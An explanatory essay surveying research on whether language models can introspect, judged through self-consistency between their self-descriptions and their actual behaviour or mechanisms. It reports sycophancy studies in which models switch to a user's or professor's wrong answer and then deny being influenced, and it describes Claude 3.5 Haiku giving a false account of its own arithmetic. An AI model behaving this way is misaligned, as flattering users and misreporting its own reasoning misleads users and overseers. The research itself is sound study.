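# Self-consistency as a test of introspection in language models

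## How a model can describe itself wrongly and still sound right

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, make statements about themselves as readily as about anything else. When a user asks one how it reached an answer or what it would do in some situation, it gives a clear reply. A self-description is a statement a model makes about its own behaviour, reasons, states or internals, which many papers call a "self-report". Researchers do not yet know whether any self-descriptions come from introspection, meaning that the model draws on its own workings to describe those workings. One test for introspection is self-consistency, which requires a model's self-descriptions to agree with what it does or computes.

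A simple sum shows why models' descriptions of themselves need testing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied the company's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is a correct way to add, and the one schools teach, but the researchers traced the model's computation and found that it had used a different method. One path through the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the network then combined the two.

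### What happens between the question and the answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. At each step, the network turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them. Some components move information between token positions, and others process the information at a single position. The last layer yields a probability for each possible next token, and the system picks one of the likely ones.

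Training fixes a language model's parameters, which are the network's numerical settings and usually number in the billions. They hold what the model has learned and stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer and word position for a particular text, so they change with the text. When people speak loosely of what is "going on inside" a model as it answers, they mean the activations.

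Raw activations are hard to read because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that respond to one recognisable kind of input. Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable stand-in for Haiku, with 30 million features, that approximately reproduces the original's activations. They used it to map how features influence one another on a given prompt. For 36 + 59, one chain of features led from "add something near 57" to "the sum is near 92". A second chain detected a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and led to "the sum ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Haiku had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do, but it used an estimate where a person would carry the 1.

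The researchers drew the graph again for the conversation in which they asked for an explanation, and found the same features behind the 95, so the model had not switched to the school method there. The feature for "6 plus 9" also appeared in unexpected places, such as a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year of publication. To test the single-digit table, the researchers swapped that feature for the one for "9 plus 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was using the table to get the last digit.

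These findings are inferred from a simplified copy of the network. The researchers estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) calls the 2025 results suggestive rather than definitive on whether large models run textbook algorithms, and doubts that the addition circuits found so far fully explain how models add. Dalton experimented on Olmo-3-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, and found that simple classifiers could detect from its activations whether a column of a sum was receiving a carry. Dalton then used activation patching to replace activations from one sum with those from a matched sum with the opposite carry. Across 64 test pairs, the answer never changed in the way the swapped carry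 required. The network therefore seems to contain information about carrying, but this doesn't prove that it uses that information to add. The claim that Haiku did not do what it described is well supported, but it concerns one small model from 2024 and one kind of sum, and doesn't show whether later models describe their arithmetic any better.

### Why the explanation comes so easily

The mismatch makes more sense given how a model learns. In pre-training, the first stage, the network predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters to make each prediction a little better. For sums, this favours any internal method that produces the right digits, whether or not it resembles the one taught in school. To predict explanations of sums, however, the model has to match what people write, and people write about carrying the one. Anthropic's *Tracing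 the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the study, suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating human explanations, but learned to do arithmetic without that guidance.

Later training does not obviously close the gap. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, a helpful "Assistant". If they are right, the model answers questions about itself as this character would, and a well-read, human-like assistant who has just added 36 and 59 would naturally mention the carry. The training text also contains many reports by people of their own thoughts and feelings. These reports supply what Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language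 Models*, calls "a playbook for acting like introspective agents", which a model can follow whether or not it can introspect.

A fluent self-description is weak evidence of introspection. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a model is asked how it added two numbers. If it carried the 1 and had some access to its own arithmetic, it would write "carried the 1". A model with no such access would write the same thing, because that is what people write when they explain addition. The sentence is about equally likely in both cases, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the model can introspect.

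Reading the wording more closely doesn't help much either, because an answer can look like real working whether or not the model did the calculation it describes. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude solve a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, and the working Claude wrote out was a fair account. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which Claude could not easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they could find no trace of it inside the model.

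A plausible self-description that a model produces without access to the thing described is usually called a confabulation, a term from the study of people. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, adopts Coltheart and Turner's definition, in which someone who has no access to the answer to a question gives one anyway instead of saying "I don't know", with no intention to deceive. A confabulation in this sense can be true. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the standard design for such networks). The description is correct, but the model may produce it only because its developers trained it to, rather than because it inspected its own architecture.

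### Giving a model something new to describe

Because the good guesses come from human text, researchers can try to give a model a trait that human text does not predict. They do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) fine-tuned models to make choices on behalf of invented characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines using five weights, one for each attribute of a machine, such as its noise or its price. Each machine's score is the sum of its attributes multiplied by their weights, and Samsa takes the machine with the higher score. The training examples show only pairs of machines and the right choice, not the weights. The weights are also random, so the model cannot work them out from common sense about what people want in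 a washing machine. The researchers can then ask the model to state the weights and compare its answer with the choices it makes.

Atkinson and colleagues put each choice and each request for Samsa's weights in a separate context window, the stretch of text a model receives at one time. If the request came after a long run of Samsa's choices in the same window, the model could work out the pattern by reading them, as could anyone else with the transcript. A fresh window contains neither the earlier text nor the activations the network computed over it. Only the parameters carry over, so a correct answer has to come from what training stored in them, or from luck.

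A fresh context window works for questions about a model's lasting dispositions, but not for questions about a passing state. Whatever was happening in Haiku as it produced 95, for example, is gone once the text is gone. Researchers have to ask about a passing state in the same window where it occurred, and find another way to stop the model from simply reading its own output.

### Subjects, observers and the truth

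Psychologists found the same problem in people half a century ago. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asking 52 passers-by which was the best quality, and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced their choice.

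The stocking study shows that people can be wrong about their reasons, and two other studies in the same article also show where the wrong reasons come from, by adding outside observers. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words. The experimenters had chosen some pairs to prompt a particular answer later. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average the cues doubled the rate of such answers, from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said Tide, students said that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it, and almost never mentioned the word pair. The researchers then described the experiment to people who hadn't taken part and asked them how likely each cue was to affect each answer. The observers' estimates correlated with the students' reports, but both had a slightly negative correlation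 with the cues' real effects.

The second study, by Nisbett and Bellows, made the three-way comparison more fully. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors in what the readers were told, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw a file answered the same question from one-line summaries. Because the experimenters controlled what each reader was told, they could measure a factor's true effect by comparing the ratings of readers who were told about it with the ratings of those who were not.

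| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses (correlation) | Readers' reports and true effects (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | .89 | −.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | .84 | .14 |
| How flexible | .77 | .11 |
| How intelligent | .99 | .94 |

On three of the four ratings, the readers' accounts of what had influenced them were almost unrelated to what actually had, and the observers did no better. This limits the result, because a tie between two groups that both do badly shows only that neither had useful information. Nisbett and Wilson had also chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and each correlation is based on only five factors.

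The row for intelligence is more useful for the study of language models. The readers were almost perfectly accurate, but the observers, who had made no judgement of their own, scored .98 because they knew, as everyone does, that good grades make a person seem clever. Without the observers' scores, a psychologist would have credited the readers with excellent insight into their own judgement. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report does not prove awareness, and that psychologists should speak of awareness only where a person's report is more accurate than an observer's.

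People can pass that stricter test. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each with nine attributes, and then state how much weight they had given each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the weights that best fitted the choices at .80 and .86 on average in two studies of homes, and at .57 for films. Observers saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy, which put them in a far better position than the observers in 1977. Their correlations were still clearly lower, by an average of .17 for homes and .25 for films. The older finding therefore does not hold for every kind of self-description, which Morris and colleagues could show only by comparing participants with observers.

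Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the same lesson applies to language models, so a self-report is no evidence of introspection if the input alone is enough to produce it. Here the three parties are the model, which describes itself; a second system, which guesses from the same text; and the researchers, who record what the model really does or computes. If the model were more accurate than the second system, that would point to what the literature calls privileged access. Haiku's account of its sum failed at the first step because it was false. A true account is harder to judge, because it could still be just a good guess.

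## The definition of self-consistency

To judge whether a self-description is true, researchers must first decide what it should match. Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, defines introspection in language models as "privileged, causal self-consistency" between a model's explanations of itself and its behaviour or mechanisms. (The blog post's header gives the year as 2024, but its citation entry gives February 2026, and it was written in response to Lindsey's 2025 work.) Self-consistency requires the model's descriptions to "accurately characterize its own external behaviors or internal mechanisms". "Causal" means that a change in the behaviour should change the description, and vice versa. "Privileged" means that another model with the same resources could not describe the first one as well. Atkinson and colleagues similarly reserve the word introspection for self-reports that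 match behaviour and have a causal link to it.

Li gives the example of a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. Suppose tests show that the model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to change its diagnosis to whatever the user suggests, even when the clinical evidence supports a different one. A self-consistent model would report that the user's suggestion is influencing its diagnosis. Self-consistency therefore doesn't require good behaviour, because a sycophantic model passes as long as it reports its sycophancy.

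An older technique has the same name. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to get better answers by sampling several lines of reasoning for one question and keeping the most common final answer. The technique compares the answers only with one another, not with anything the model states about itself, so a model could reach the same answer in every sample and still describe its method wrongly.

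### Behaviour and mechanisms

Behavioural descriptions concern a model's observable outputs. They may give the exact words the model will produce in some context, a pattern across many outputs, or a systematic difference that appears when researchers change the input in a controlled way, as with the user's suggested diagnosis. Mechanistic descriptions concern the network's internal features, parameters, or circuits (groups of connected components that together carry out part of the computation).

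A model's statement about itself can be true of its behaviour but false of its mechanisms. If Haiku had written that its tens digit goes up by one whenever the ones digits add up to ten or more, the statement would have been true of its outputs, because correct sums follow that rule. But it would have been a false account of Haiku's method, since the network combined an estimate with a memorised last digit. Before scoring a claim, a tester has to determine whether it is about behaviour or mechanisms, and a phrase like "I took the patient's age into account" could be about either.

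### A score for agreement

Developers usually train and test a model one answer at a time. This can miss sycophancy, because each answer may look reasonable alone and the fault shows only when someone compares the answers that different users get. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, therefore propose scoring answers together. They take two related inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the model's outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$. A consistency function, φ, gives the four a single number, which is higher when the outputs fit together better. A model can answer the same input differently each time, so its score is an average over the outputs it might give:

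$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1),\; y_2 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_2)}\left[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ denotes the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to outputs for input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. The definition extends from two inputs to any number.

At what Pres and colleagues call the instance level, all the inputs are ordinary tasks and none of them asks about the model. The researcher picks a relation R between inputs and a relation S that the outputs should have whenever R holds:

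$$\phi = \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1, y_2)\right] - 1$$

The bracket equals 1 if the rule "if R, then S" holds and 0 if it fails, so φ is 0 for agreement and −1 for conflict. In a test for sycophancy, R holds when two prompts ask the same question but reveal different user preferences, and S holds when the two answers mean the same thing.

At the meta level, one input is a question about the model, and φ checks the model's reply against its behaviour on a set of ordinary inputs. If the reply claims a trait, φ checks whether that trait describes the model's behaviour on each input. This is self-consistency in Li's sense, and a model can have it without being consistent at the instance level, or the reverse. A model that changes its answers to match every suggestion, and says that it does, is inconsistent at the instance level but consistent at the meta level. If developers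 then removed this sycophancy but the model still reported it, the model would be consistent at the instance level and inconsistent at the meta level.

Pres and colleagues sort self-descriptions by subject and by type. The two types are counterfactual explanations, which explain a difference between two nearly identical cases, and properties, which state something that many cases share.

| What the model describes | Counterfactual | Property |
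|---|---|---|
| Internal mechanisms | Why replacing an activation changes the answer | Which class of inputs a feature responds to |
| Behaviour | "I would refuse this request but not that one" | "I am honest" |
| Uncertainty | "I am more confident about this question than that one" | "I get about 70% of maths questions right" |
| Weights | How fine-tuning on one example rather than another would shift its behaviour | "Training on these texts makes my style formal" |

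Li counts parameters among the mechanisms, but the table puts the weights, which are parameters, in a separate row for the effects of training. Only the uncertainty row requires an answer key from outside the model for scoring. The table also has no place for a prediction of the exact words a model will produce in one context, which Li lists first among behavioural descriptions, because such a prediction neither compares two cases nor sums up many.

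### Twenty pairs of questions

Suppose someone asks a model how it treats users' opinions, and it replies, "I ignore the user's suggested answer." *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports similar denials from some models, which always answer zero when researchers ask about their sycophancy. Now suppose a tester asks the model 20 multiple-choice questions twice each, in separate context windows. The first version gives no user opinion, and the second adds that the user favours a wrong option that the model did not choose the first time. The model switches to the user's option on 7 of the 20 questions.

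The tester now compares the model's description with each pair. In 13 pairs the description holds and φ is 0. In 7 it fails and φ is −1. The mean is

$$\frac{13 \times 0 + 7 \times (-1)}{20} = -0.35$$

on a scale from −1 to 0. The opposite description, "I always adopt the user's answer", would have scored −0.65.

Seven in 20 is a realistic figure. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 questions, each with and without a sentence attributing a wrong answer to a Stanford professor. The models switched to the professor's answer in 2,034 of 5,976 runs, or 34%.

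The score of −0.35 depends on applying φ to one pair at a time. If φ were applied to all 20 pairs at once, it would return −1, because "I ignore the user's suggested answer" is a general claim and one clear exception refutes it. The formalism allows either choice. Applying φ pair by pair measures how often the description would mislead a user, whereas applying it to the whole set tests whether the description is true.

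### Why vague descriptions score too well

Suppose the model had instead written, "I am sometimes influenced by the user's suggestion." This vaguer claim raises the mean score from −0.35 to a perfect 0, because "sometimes" is consistent with each of the 20 pairs, whether or not the answer moved. The mean would also be 0 if the answer had moved in 2 pairs or in 18.

One remedy is to measure how well a reader could predict the model's behaviour from the description. The reader uses each description to estimate the probability that the answer will move. The tester squares the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the answer moves, 0 if it stays) and averages the squares over the 20 pairs, so a lower error is better. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical case in which the seven answers that moved were on the only seven physics questions in the set.

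| Description | Mean φ, pair by pair | Reader's forecast of a move | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I ignore the user's suggestion" | −0.35 | 0% | 0.35 |
| "I am sometimes influenced" | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| "I adopt it about one time in three" | 0 | 33% | 0.23 |
| "I adopt it on physics questions only" | 0 | 100% for physics, otherwise 0% | 0 |

The forecasts distinguish the last three descriptions, which the φ column does not. They also put the vague description ahead of the false one, which seems right, since a reader who believed the denial would be badly wrong seven times. However, the 50% in the second row is an assumption. A reader who took "sometimes" to mean one time in three would predict as well as with the third description, but the number would be the reader's own guess. A fair score has to subtract what the reader could have predicted without the description.

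Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, do this for explanations of single answers. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer a similar question. It makes this prediction once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

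$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much of the possible improvement in a predictor's accuracy an explanation provides. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the score is 25%, because accuracy could have risen by 20 points and rose by 5. An empty explanation scores 0%, and a misleading one scores below that. Scores across 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried some information, but much less than a predictor could use.

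A model can also score well by mentioning everything. One common test inserts a word into the input and counts how often the explanation mentions that word when the insertion changes the model's answer. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole input every time, even though such explanations carry no information about which words mattered. They also prove that a score based on correlation avoids this flaw, because it includes the cases where the inserted word had no effect. In the 20 pairs, a model that ended every reply with "your suggestion influenced me" would report all 7 real cases of influence, but it would say the same in the other 13, so a reader couldn't tell which were which.

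When testers do require specific descriptions, models often get them wrong. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had seven models predict, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000, given their age and education. Each model then had to alter the person's details so that its own prediction would flip, and the researchers tested this by asking it for a prediction on the altered case in a new context window. On the income task, 97% of the alterations worked, averaged over the models. When the researchers asked for the smallest alteration that would work, only 36% did. Successful alterations were often uninformative. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to change a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house the dataset allowed. Knowing that o3 considers such a house expensive tells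 a reader almost nothing about where it draws the line.

Descriptions of model internals have the same weakness. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed human labels for 722 features in two small models. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers, and 82% of features shared their label with at least one other. The usual scoring method checks whether a label fits the inputs that activate a feature, so it doesn't penalise a label that also fits other features. McCann proposes also scoring whether a label distinguishes a feature from its neighbours.

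A self-description can also be too detailed to be useful. A model could list its answers to all 20 pairs, which would be perfectly specific but no easier to use than the transcripts. For models that state scientific rules, Pres and colleagues require an explanation to be simpler than the system it explains, and a good self-description has to meet a similar condition.

### What the description has to match

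With only 7 in 20 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 18% to 57%, so the test could not show that "about one time in three" is better than "about half the time".

More questions would narrow the interval, but the model's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the suggestion. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the variation from sampling the same prompt again with the variation from rewording it without changing its meaning. When Qwen-3 8B answered a set of factual questions, two samples of the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, while answers to two different wordings differed 17.2% of the time. Even when models always picked the most likely token, repeated runs of the same prompt differed in up to 4.9% of cases.

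Adding a user's opinion to a question also changes its wording, so some of the seven answers might have changed without any sycophancy. A tester can estimate how many by adding an irrelevant sentence to the plain version and counting how often the answer changes to the same wrong option. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ran a similar check by rewording the income task 50 times and having one model, Llama 3.3 70B, repeat its predictions under every version. Of the alterations that had failed to flip its prediction, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings, so unstable behaviour cannot explain most of the model's errors about itself.

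The result also depends on the choice of questions and suggestions. Young's hints were more explicit than those in earlier work, which Young notes may have made models follow and acknowledge them more often. A model that claims to ignore suggestions might do so when they come from a hesitant user but not when they come from a Stanford professor.

For a model's internals, the difficulty arises earlier, because researchers cannot directly record what a feature means. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct each of the model's activations from a few items in a large dictionary. People or other models then label each item based on the text that activates it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats each label as a hypothesis that still needs to be tested on new examples.

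Experimental results support this caution. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In their more realistic setting, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. On real activations, autoencoders with key parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start.

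Feature labels written by people can also be unreliable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated some part of a network. They found a pattern for 80% of the network's real coordinates and 82% of directions chosen at random, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. So if a model's description of a feature disagrees with the label, the label may be wrong, and even if they agree, both may be plausible but false.

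Interventions give a firmer standard. Pres and colleagues describe a case in which a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Researchers use activation patching to replace an activation with one from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the answer becomes "Italy". If the model has stated which layer it uses to retrieve the location of Paris, φ can compare that statement with the replacement's effect on the output. Researchers observe the output directly, so they don't need to label any features, but the comparison covers only the activations they replace.

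### Choosing φ

Pres and colleagues anticipate the objection that their framework only shifts the difficulty to choosing φ and collecting the right sets of inputs. They reply that this shift makes the problem easier, because checking whether two responses agree is easier than producing a consistent response from scratch, and the framework requires only behaviour that models can already produce. A language model can do much of the checking from a prompt that describes φ, and it can also propose related inputs. They concede that a model might satisfy φ merely by giving answers so cautious that they never contradict anything, so training should also reward helpfulness and specificity.

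The reply works well for the 20 pairs because the description makes a definite claim, the answers are single letters, and a short program can compare the two. It is less convincing when φ has to interpret free text. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took the 2,034 cases in which the professor's opinion had changed a model's answer and checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged this. A keyword search backed by a panel of three language models found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4, judging the same cases, found one in 53.9%. The two methods disagreed in 885 cases, and in 883 of those only the panel method found an acknowledgement.

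Young attributes the gap to what each method counted. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude counted only reasoning that relied on the professor's opinion. Both are defensible readings of "acknowledges the suggestion", and the choice affects comparisons between models as well as the overall rate. Across all hint types in the study, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

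Changing the judge doesn't remove the choice. Pres and colleagues suggest human raters as one option, but warn that people are especially susceptible to plausible-sounding explanations. They also suggest a stronger form of self-consistency, in which the judge shares its parameters with the model under test. The same misconception about itself could then lead the model to give a false description and the judge to accept it.

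## What accuracy leaves out

A model could score perfectly for agreement and still have no insight into itself. Suppose Li's diagnostic model outputs "I tend to go along with what users suggest", and tests confirm this. A model can arrive at that statement in several ways, some of which don't depend on its own sycophancy.

### Four routes to a true statement

A model that correctly describes itself as sycophantic may have learned this as a fact about AI. Research papers and news stories report that chatbots flatter their users, and a model trained on them can repeat this about itself, much as it can repeat that it is a transformer. To rule this out, a tester changes the trait and asks again. If developers train the sycophancy away and the model still describes itself as sycophantic, it is repeating what it learned earlier in training.

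A model's accurate statement about itself may be true of assistants in general. A model that plays a polite, helpful character might call itself accommodating because such characters usually are, and nearly any assistant could say the same and be right. One can check this by asking other models the same question and scoring their answers against the first model's behaviour. If their answers fit as well as its own, its answer contains nothing specific to it. The comparison is informative only where assistants differ, which is one reason to give a model an unusual trait, such as Gregor Samsa's random weights.

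A model may have inferred an accurate report about itself from its own earlier text. If it has already changed two diagnoses in the conversation, it can read those changes just as the user can. For lasting traits, the tester can remove this evidence by starting a fresh context window. For passing states, the tester can ask for the report before the model has written anything revealing, or show the transcript to a second model and see whether it reaches the same answer.

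Finally, the influence of the user's suggestion may itself have caused the model's statement about it, through the network's own computation. No single test establishes this. The closest is to change how sycophantic the model is and check whether its description of itself changes too. But the description can change with the trait and still depend on the text, because a more sycophantic model changes more diagnoses and can then read those changes in the conversation. Much of the disagreement over how to define introspection is about whether this indirect route matters.

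### A causal link, in one direction or both

The most permissive definition of introspection comes from Comșa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). A self-report is introspective, on their definition, if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process, even an indirect one, links that state to the report. They call this definition lightweight, but it still excludes some reports. When they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. Some of the steps might loosely correspond to something in the network, but Comșa and Shanahan don't count the report as introspective, because imitation of human writers explains the list far better than any link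 to what the model did.

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls the causal requirement "grounding", meaning that if the internal state had been different, the description would have been different. Li also wants the description to affect what it describes. For example, if developers train the diagnostic model to state that it ignores users' suggestions, it should start to ignore them.

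This reverse direction has more to do with control than with self-knowledge. A person who announces that they have given up sugar, and then gives it up, has made a statement come true rather than reported a fact. Li wants the reverse direction because it would let people steer a model through its descriptions of itself and make its behaviour easier to predict. The forward direction would help reveal unintended side effects of training.

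Li concedes that perhaps no model can meet the requirement for every kind of training, since training might damage the mechanism that produces the descriptions. Conversely, training can instil a disposition and a matching description separately, so the two may change together although neither causes the other. Researchers call this causal bypassing.

### Can a model tell its own temperature?

Comșa and Shanahan's other example has become the main test case for these definitions. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called the sampling temperature determines how strongly the system favours the high scorers. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the token's probability is

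$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, the highest-scoring one has an 87% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 0.5, 67% at 1 and 56% at 1.5. The lowest-scoring one's chance rises from 2% at 0.5 to 15% at 1.5. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text less predictable and more odd.

Temperature suits a test of introspection because people have nothing like it, so a model can't answer by copying people's reports about their own minds. The user or developer sets it for each request, so the model can't have memorised the value in training either. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the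 largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high".

Comșa and Shanahan count these answers as a minimal case of introspection because a causal chain connects the temperature setting to the answer. The temperature shaped the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from that style to its answer. They add that a model could do the same reasoning in a hidden monologue before it replies. They present the exchanges as illustrations and do not measure how often the model answers correctly.

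In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person reads it and correctly says they have a fever, their body has caused an accurate report, but nobody would call this introspection.

They also ran two experiments on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, they asked each model for a sentence that was "factual", "crazy" or of no specified kind, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from *World of Warcraft*). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and had the model judge its own temperature after each sentence. All four models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one,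 whatever the real setting. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants.

In the second experiment, Song and colleagues compared the models' original self-judgements with judgements made from the prompt and the sentence alone. They took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and asked all four models to judge the temperature of their own sentences and each other's. The original self-judgements were no more accurate than the judgements models made about one another. Neither these nor the models' new judgements of their own sentences were better than chance.

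The first result is strong evidence that the answers follow the style of the text. The second is weaker than it looks because both sides did equally badly, as in Nisbett and Wilson's study. Two-thirds of the prompts fixed the style in advance, so the temperature had little visible effect on the text. Song and colleagues also couldn't use the original Gemini models, which Google had withdrawn. Comșa and Shanahan had chosen Gemini 1.0 Pro because its writing varied more with temperature than its successor's did, so the newer models' writing may have contained fewer clues to the temperature.

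The argument from the thermometer does not depend on these numbers. The system applies the temperature only after the network has computed its scores, so the network's activations for the first word are identical at every setting. The temperature can affect later activations only through the words it helped to choose, which anyone can read. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) gives a procedure for estimating the temperature of any text by finding the setting at which a given language model would have been most likely to produce it. Applied to text that people wrote, the procedure gives most collections a temperature near 1, with jokes at 1.1 and Python code at 0.9.

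Mikhaylovskiy's method also suggests how a model could have an advantage over an outsider. A model computes the probability of each possible word before the system picks one, and an outsider without those probabilities has to approximate them. A model that compared its words with those probabilities might therefore detect a high temperature where a reader saw only an odd sentence. The models that Song and colleagues tested showed no sign of doing so.

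### Knowing more than an outsider

In philosophy, privileged access means a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger, which a hungry person simply knows but others have to judge from the person's face, words or physiology. The paper proposes a strict version for language models, in which a model has privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode that quantity and an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. In the paper's experiment, the model had to repeat one fixed sentence while trying to raise a score that the researchers computed from its activations, so the text revealed nothing about what the score measured. The four models they tested showed no reliable control over the score.

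Song and colleagues include the comparison with outsiders in their definition of introspection. A process counts as introspection if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. The process may make mistakes, as long as an outsider would make more. They define it this way because, if a model's reports about itself are no better than an outside evaluator's, people may as well use the evaluator.

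Li's condition is similar, but the outsider is a second model with equal resources, which also sees the first model's inputs and outputs.

The result depends on what the outside observer is allowed to do. In the experiment with Samsa's weights, an observer who sees only the request to state the weights has no evidence about them, but one who can ask the model for hundreds of choices between washing machines can estimate them statistically. Singh and colleagues make this point about an earlier experiment with the same design, and they interpret Song and colleagues' definition as allowing the second observer. That interpretation is open to question, because collecting hundreds of choices takes far more computation than a single answer does.

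The same disagreement arises over self-simulation, in which a model works out internally what it would answer and then describes that answer. Singh and colleagues accept that this satisfies privileged access, because nobody could recover the simulated answer from the prompt alone. Li intends the condition to exclude it, because a second model could run the first, read its answer and describe it equally well.

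Lindsey requires internality rather than a separate condition about outsiders, meaning that the state's influence on the description must not pass through the model's sampled output. A model that detects its own obsession with a topic after writing several sentences about it fails this condition. Li considers privileged access more concrete and more flexible than internality, because it permits some written reasoning. A network's last layers can affect its early layers only through the next token, so a model may have to write something before it can report on its late layers. Li allows this if another model could not reconstruct the description from the written reasoning alone.

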